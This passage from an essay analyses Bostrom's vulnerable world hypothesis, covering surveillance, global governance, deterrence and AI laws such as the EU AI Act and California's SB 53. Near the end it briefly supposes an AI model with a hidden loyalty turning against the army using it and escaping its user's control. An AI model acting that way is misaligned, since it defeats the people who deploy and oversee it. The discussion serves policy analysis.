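In a similar exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, the post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* rejects worldwide real-time surveillance partly because it would make permanent totalitarianism more likely, though with little confidence in the argument. A reader commenting on another post, *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, complains that people often misread Bostrom on this subject. The reader thinks Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom's claim is somewhat broader, though it is not in itself a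 recommendation. He thinks civilization would need such surveillance for a general defence against inventions that put mass destruction within anyone's reach.

*Democratising Risk*, a book chapter on the study of existential risk, uses the term "response risk" for the danger that a proposed remedy will do more harm than good. Hanson makes a related point on Overcoming Bias. Bostrom says little about the dangers of stronger governance because he considers them well known, but Hanson thinks that anyone looking for new benefits of governance should also look for new dangers. He worries that, just as lawyers say bad cases make bad law, policy built around extreme but unlikely scenarios may go badly.

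### Global governance

Surveillance does little about a Type-2a vulnerability, even if it helps against lone attackers. A state that perfectly controls its own population can still launch a first strike, and Bostrom thinks stronger control at home may make wars between states worse. His remedy for Type-2a is global governance, meaning a reliable way to make states cooperate even when their vital security interests are at stake.

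To prevent a safe first strike, he suggests that a global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check. The institution might also keep its own arsenal to maintain the threat of retaliation. Otherwise, if one country secretly kept ten warheads after everyone else had disarmed, it could attack safely because its rivals could not retaliate, and the fear that someone had cheated could restart the arms race.

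States have rarely accepted anything like this. Bostrom calculates that the world has spent well over ten trillion dollars on nuclear weapons, although everyone would have been safer without most of them. Decades of negotiation have produced only limited disarmament. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, was much more successful, but no government thought it needed those chemicals to survive a war.

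A treaty also needs a way to detect cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. AI could be even harder to inspect. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a program that tracks submarines can run in an ordinary data centre alongside civilian programs such as weather forecasting.

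An institution strong enough to overcome these problems would be a single point of failure. Suppose the world has a 0.5% chance of nuclear war each year, and a world government would remove this danger but have a 0.1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. Over a century, the chance of war without a world government would be about 39%, and the chance of tyranny with one would be about 10%. The risk of tyranny could still be worse, because survivors of a war might rebuild, while people under a permanent tyranny could not recover. Nobody knows either annual risk, so the calculation illustrates the disagreement but can't settle it.

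Bostrom's argument requires little of the institution beyond the ability to prevent devastation. He writes that the hypothesis would be satisfied if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Such dominance could stop a nuclear war, but it could also be the outcome that people who worry about AI-enabled seizures of power most want to avoid.

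### Changing what a few governments want

Bostrom also considers changing people's motives, but he estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual this way would cut the risk from a Type-1 danger by only about 5 or 10%. This is because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. Halving the residual makes a difference only if the number needed lies between the new size and the old one. On a logarithmic scale, a halving covers about 0.3 of one of these tenfold ranges, so it removes about 10% of the risk if the uncertainty spans three ranges and about 5% if it spans six.

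Making potential attackers more peaceful could help much more where only a few states have the means to attack. Suppose seven of nine nuclear states each have a 1% chance of attacking over some period, and the other two, who are bitter rivals, each have a 15% chance. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attack is about 33%. If the two rivals became as peaceful as the others, it would fall to about 9%. That would require two governments to change, rather than the thousands of unknown individuals who would have to change if the means were widespread.

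Argentina and Brazil made a change of this kind after both returned to civilian rule in the 1980s. They had seen each other as rivals, and both had nuclear programmes outside full international control. Their leaders visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect them. But neither country had built a bomb, so each had less to give up than the United States or Russia would. A later government can also change its mind, although joint inspections make that harder to hide.

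### Why repression at home could continue

Global governance and friendlier relations between states could both succeed without freeing any political prisoners. An institution designed only to prevent devastation would have no reason to intervene when a government jailed a few thousand critics, and a ruler at peace with his neighbours would still have a motive to repress opponents at home.

Global governance could make repression worse. Bostrom argues that if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would need continuous surveillance or some equally reliable control. He compares a state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other governments would then press a democracy to watch its citizens more closely, and a dictator could present his existing surveillance as an international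 duty.

The direct checks on repression are mostly domestic. Courts can require warrants, legislatures can limit how long agencies keep data, and journalists can expose abuse. A ruler who controls all three can ignore these checks, so outsiders have to use other means, such as refusing to supply him, sheltering his critics or penalizing the people who carry out the repression.

### Whom deterrence can reach

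Deterrence works on actors who have something to lose. A harmful act is worthwhile to them when the gain they expect is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so raising either the penalty or the chance can change their decision. Bostrom thinks that even certain capture would not stop the "apocalyptic residual", his term for people who would destroy civilization even if it ruined them too.

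Companies are much easier to deter than states. If a firm makes 50 million dollars from illegal surveillance and faces a fine of 100 million, it has a financial reason to stop once it thinks the chance of paying exceeds 50%. But that chance can be low even when the firm's conduct is public knowledge. Clearview AI, for example, disputed European regulators' power to fine it.

Fines also work badly when the possible harm is more than the company is worth. Suppose releasing an AI system has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, so the expected damage is $10 billion. A company worth $10 billion can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. If it expected to make $200 million from the release, it would gain by going ahead. Regulators would have to act before the disaster, for example by requiring safety tests or insurance.

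Nielsen suggests looking into an "AI danger tax", somewhat like a carbon tax. In the example, a tax of ten billion dollars would make the company account for the whole risk. However, someone would first have to estimate the 1%. Nielsen notes that AI models can also bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them.

States can deter one another from nuclear attack because each can retaliate. Hidden operations are harder to deter, because a victim who can't prove who was responsible has nobody to punish. Even Anthropic, which could read the requests in the cases it reported, often had only low or medium confidence about who was behind them.

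Repression is probably the hardest harm to deter. A ruler who fears that he will lose power, and perhaps his life, if he stops repressing his opponents has so much at stake that few foreign penalties would outweigh it. Other governments seldom want to risk a war over how he treats his own people, and the threat of prosecution might give him another reason to stay in office. His suppliers and contractors have less at stake. A consultant who builds a surveillance platform for a fee may turn down the job if he could lose his bank account or his right to travel for taking it.

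### Whom the existing rules bind

Laws on AI are generally stricter on companies and ordinary public bodies than on armies and intelligence agencies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a good example. Article 5 bans several practices outright, and four of the bans bear directly on surveillance:

- collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build face recognition databases
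- using biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- identifying people in public places by face or other biometric data in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions

The exceptions to the last ban include searching for missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. Police normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. Companies that break the bans face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

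Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it can cover a private contractor as well as a ministry. If a police force uses the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies again. A government that wants to watch its critics therefore has an incentive to call them a threat to national security, though other European laws and courts may still restrain it. The Act mainly regulates the European market, and Article 5 doesn't expressly ban exporting a forbidden system to a police force outside the EU.

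The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has similar gaps. It excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. In Britain, Privacy International finds the government reluctant to regulate AI at all. In July 2025 the government allocated another £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in national security technology, which may include AI.

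California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and all developers of such models to report serious safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

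This threshold is far lower than Bostrom's, but most state misuse would still fall outside the definition. A surveillance system that helped a government jail thousands of people over several years would not cause an incident of the required kind. A model with a hidden loyalty might qualify if it turned against an army using it, because it would have escaped its user's control.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". A state legislature has limited power over federal agencies anyway, but the exclusion also narrows what developers must assess. If a company supplied a model for a lawful federal operation that killed more than 50 people, the law would not count that as a catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The largest developers the law covers each have annual revenue above $500 million, so one penalty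 would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

International talks on autonomous weapons concern the states that would use them, and take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 states supported a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution calling for further consultations. Russia and two other states opposed it, and the United States joined the opponents of a similar resolution the following year.

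Even a strict new protocol to the 1980 treaty might not protect people from their own government. The treaty covers civil wars as well as wars between states, but it excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A government that used armed drones against demonstrators would instead be accountable under human rights law, if any court had jurisdiction over it.

Talks between the United States and China are closer to Bostrom's concerns, because both countries can build advanced AI and have large nuclear arsenals. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. If both countries keep to this principle, a faulty AI system is less likely to start a war. The principle doesn't stop either country from using AI to find the other's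 submarines, and neither can easily check what software the other has put in its command system.
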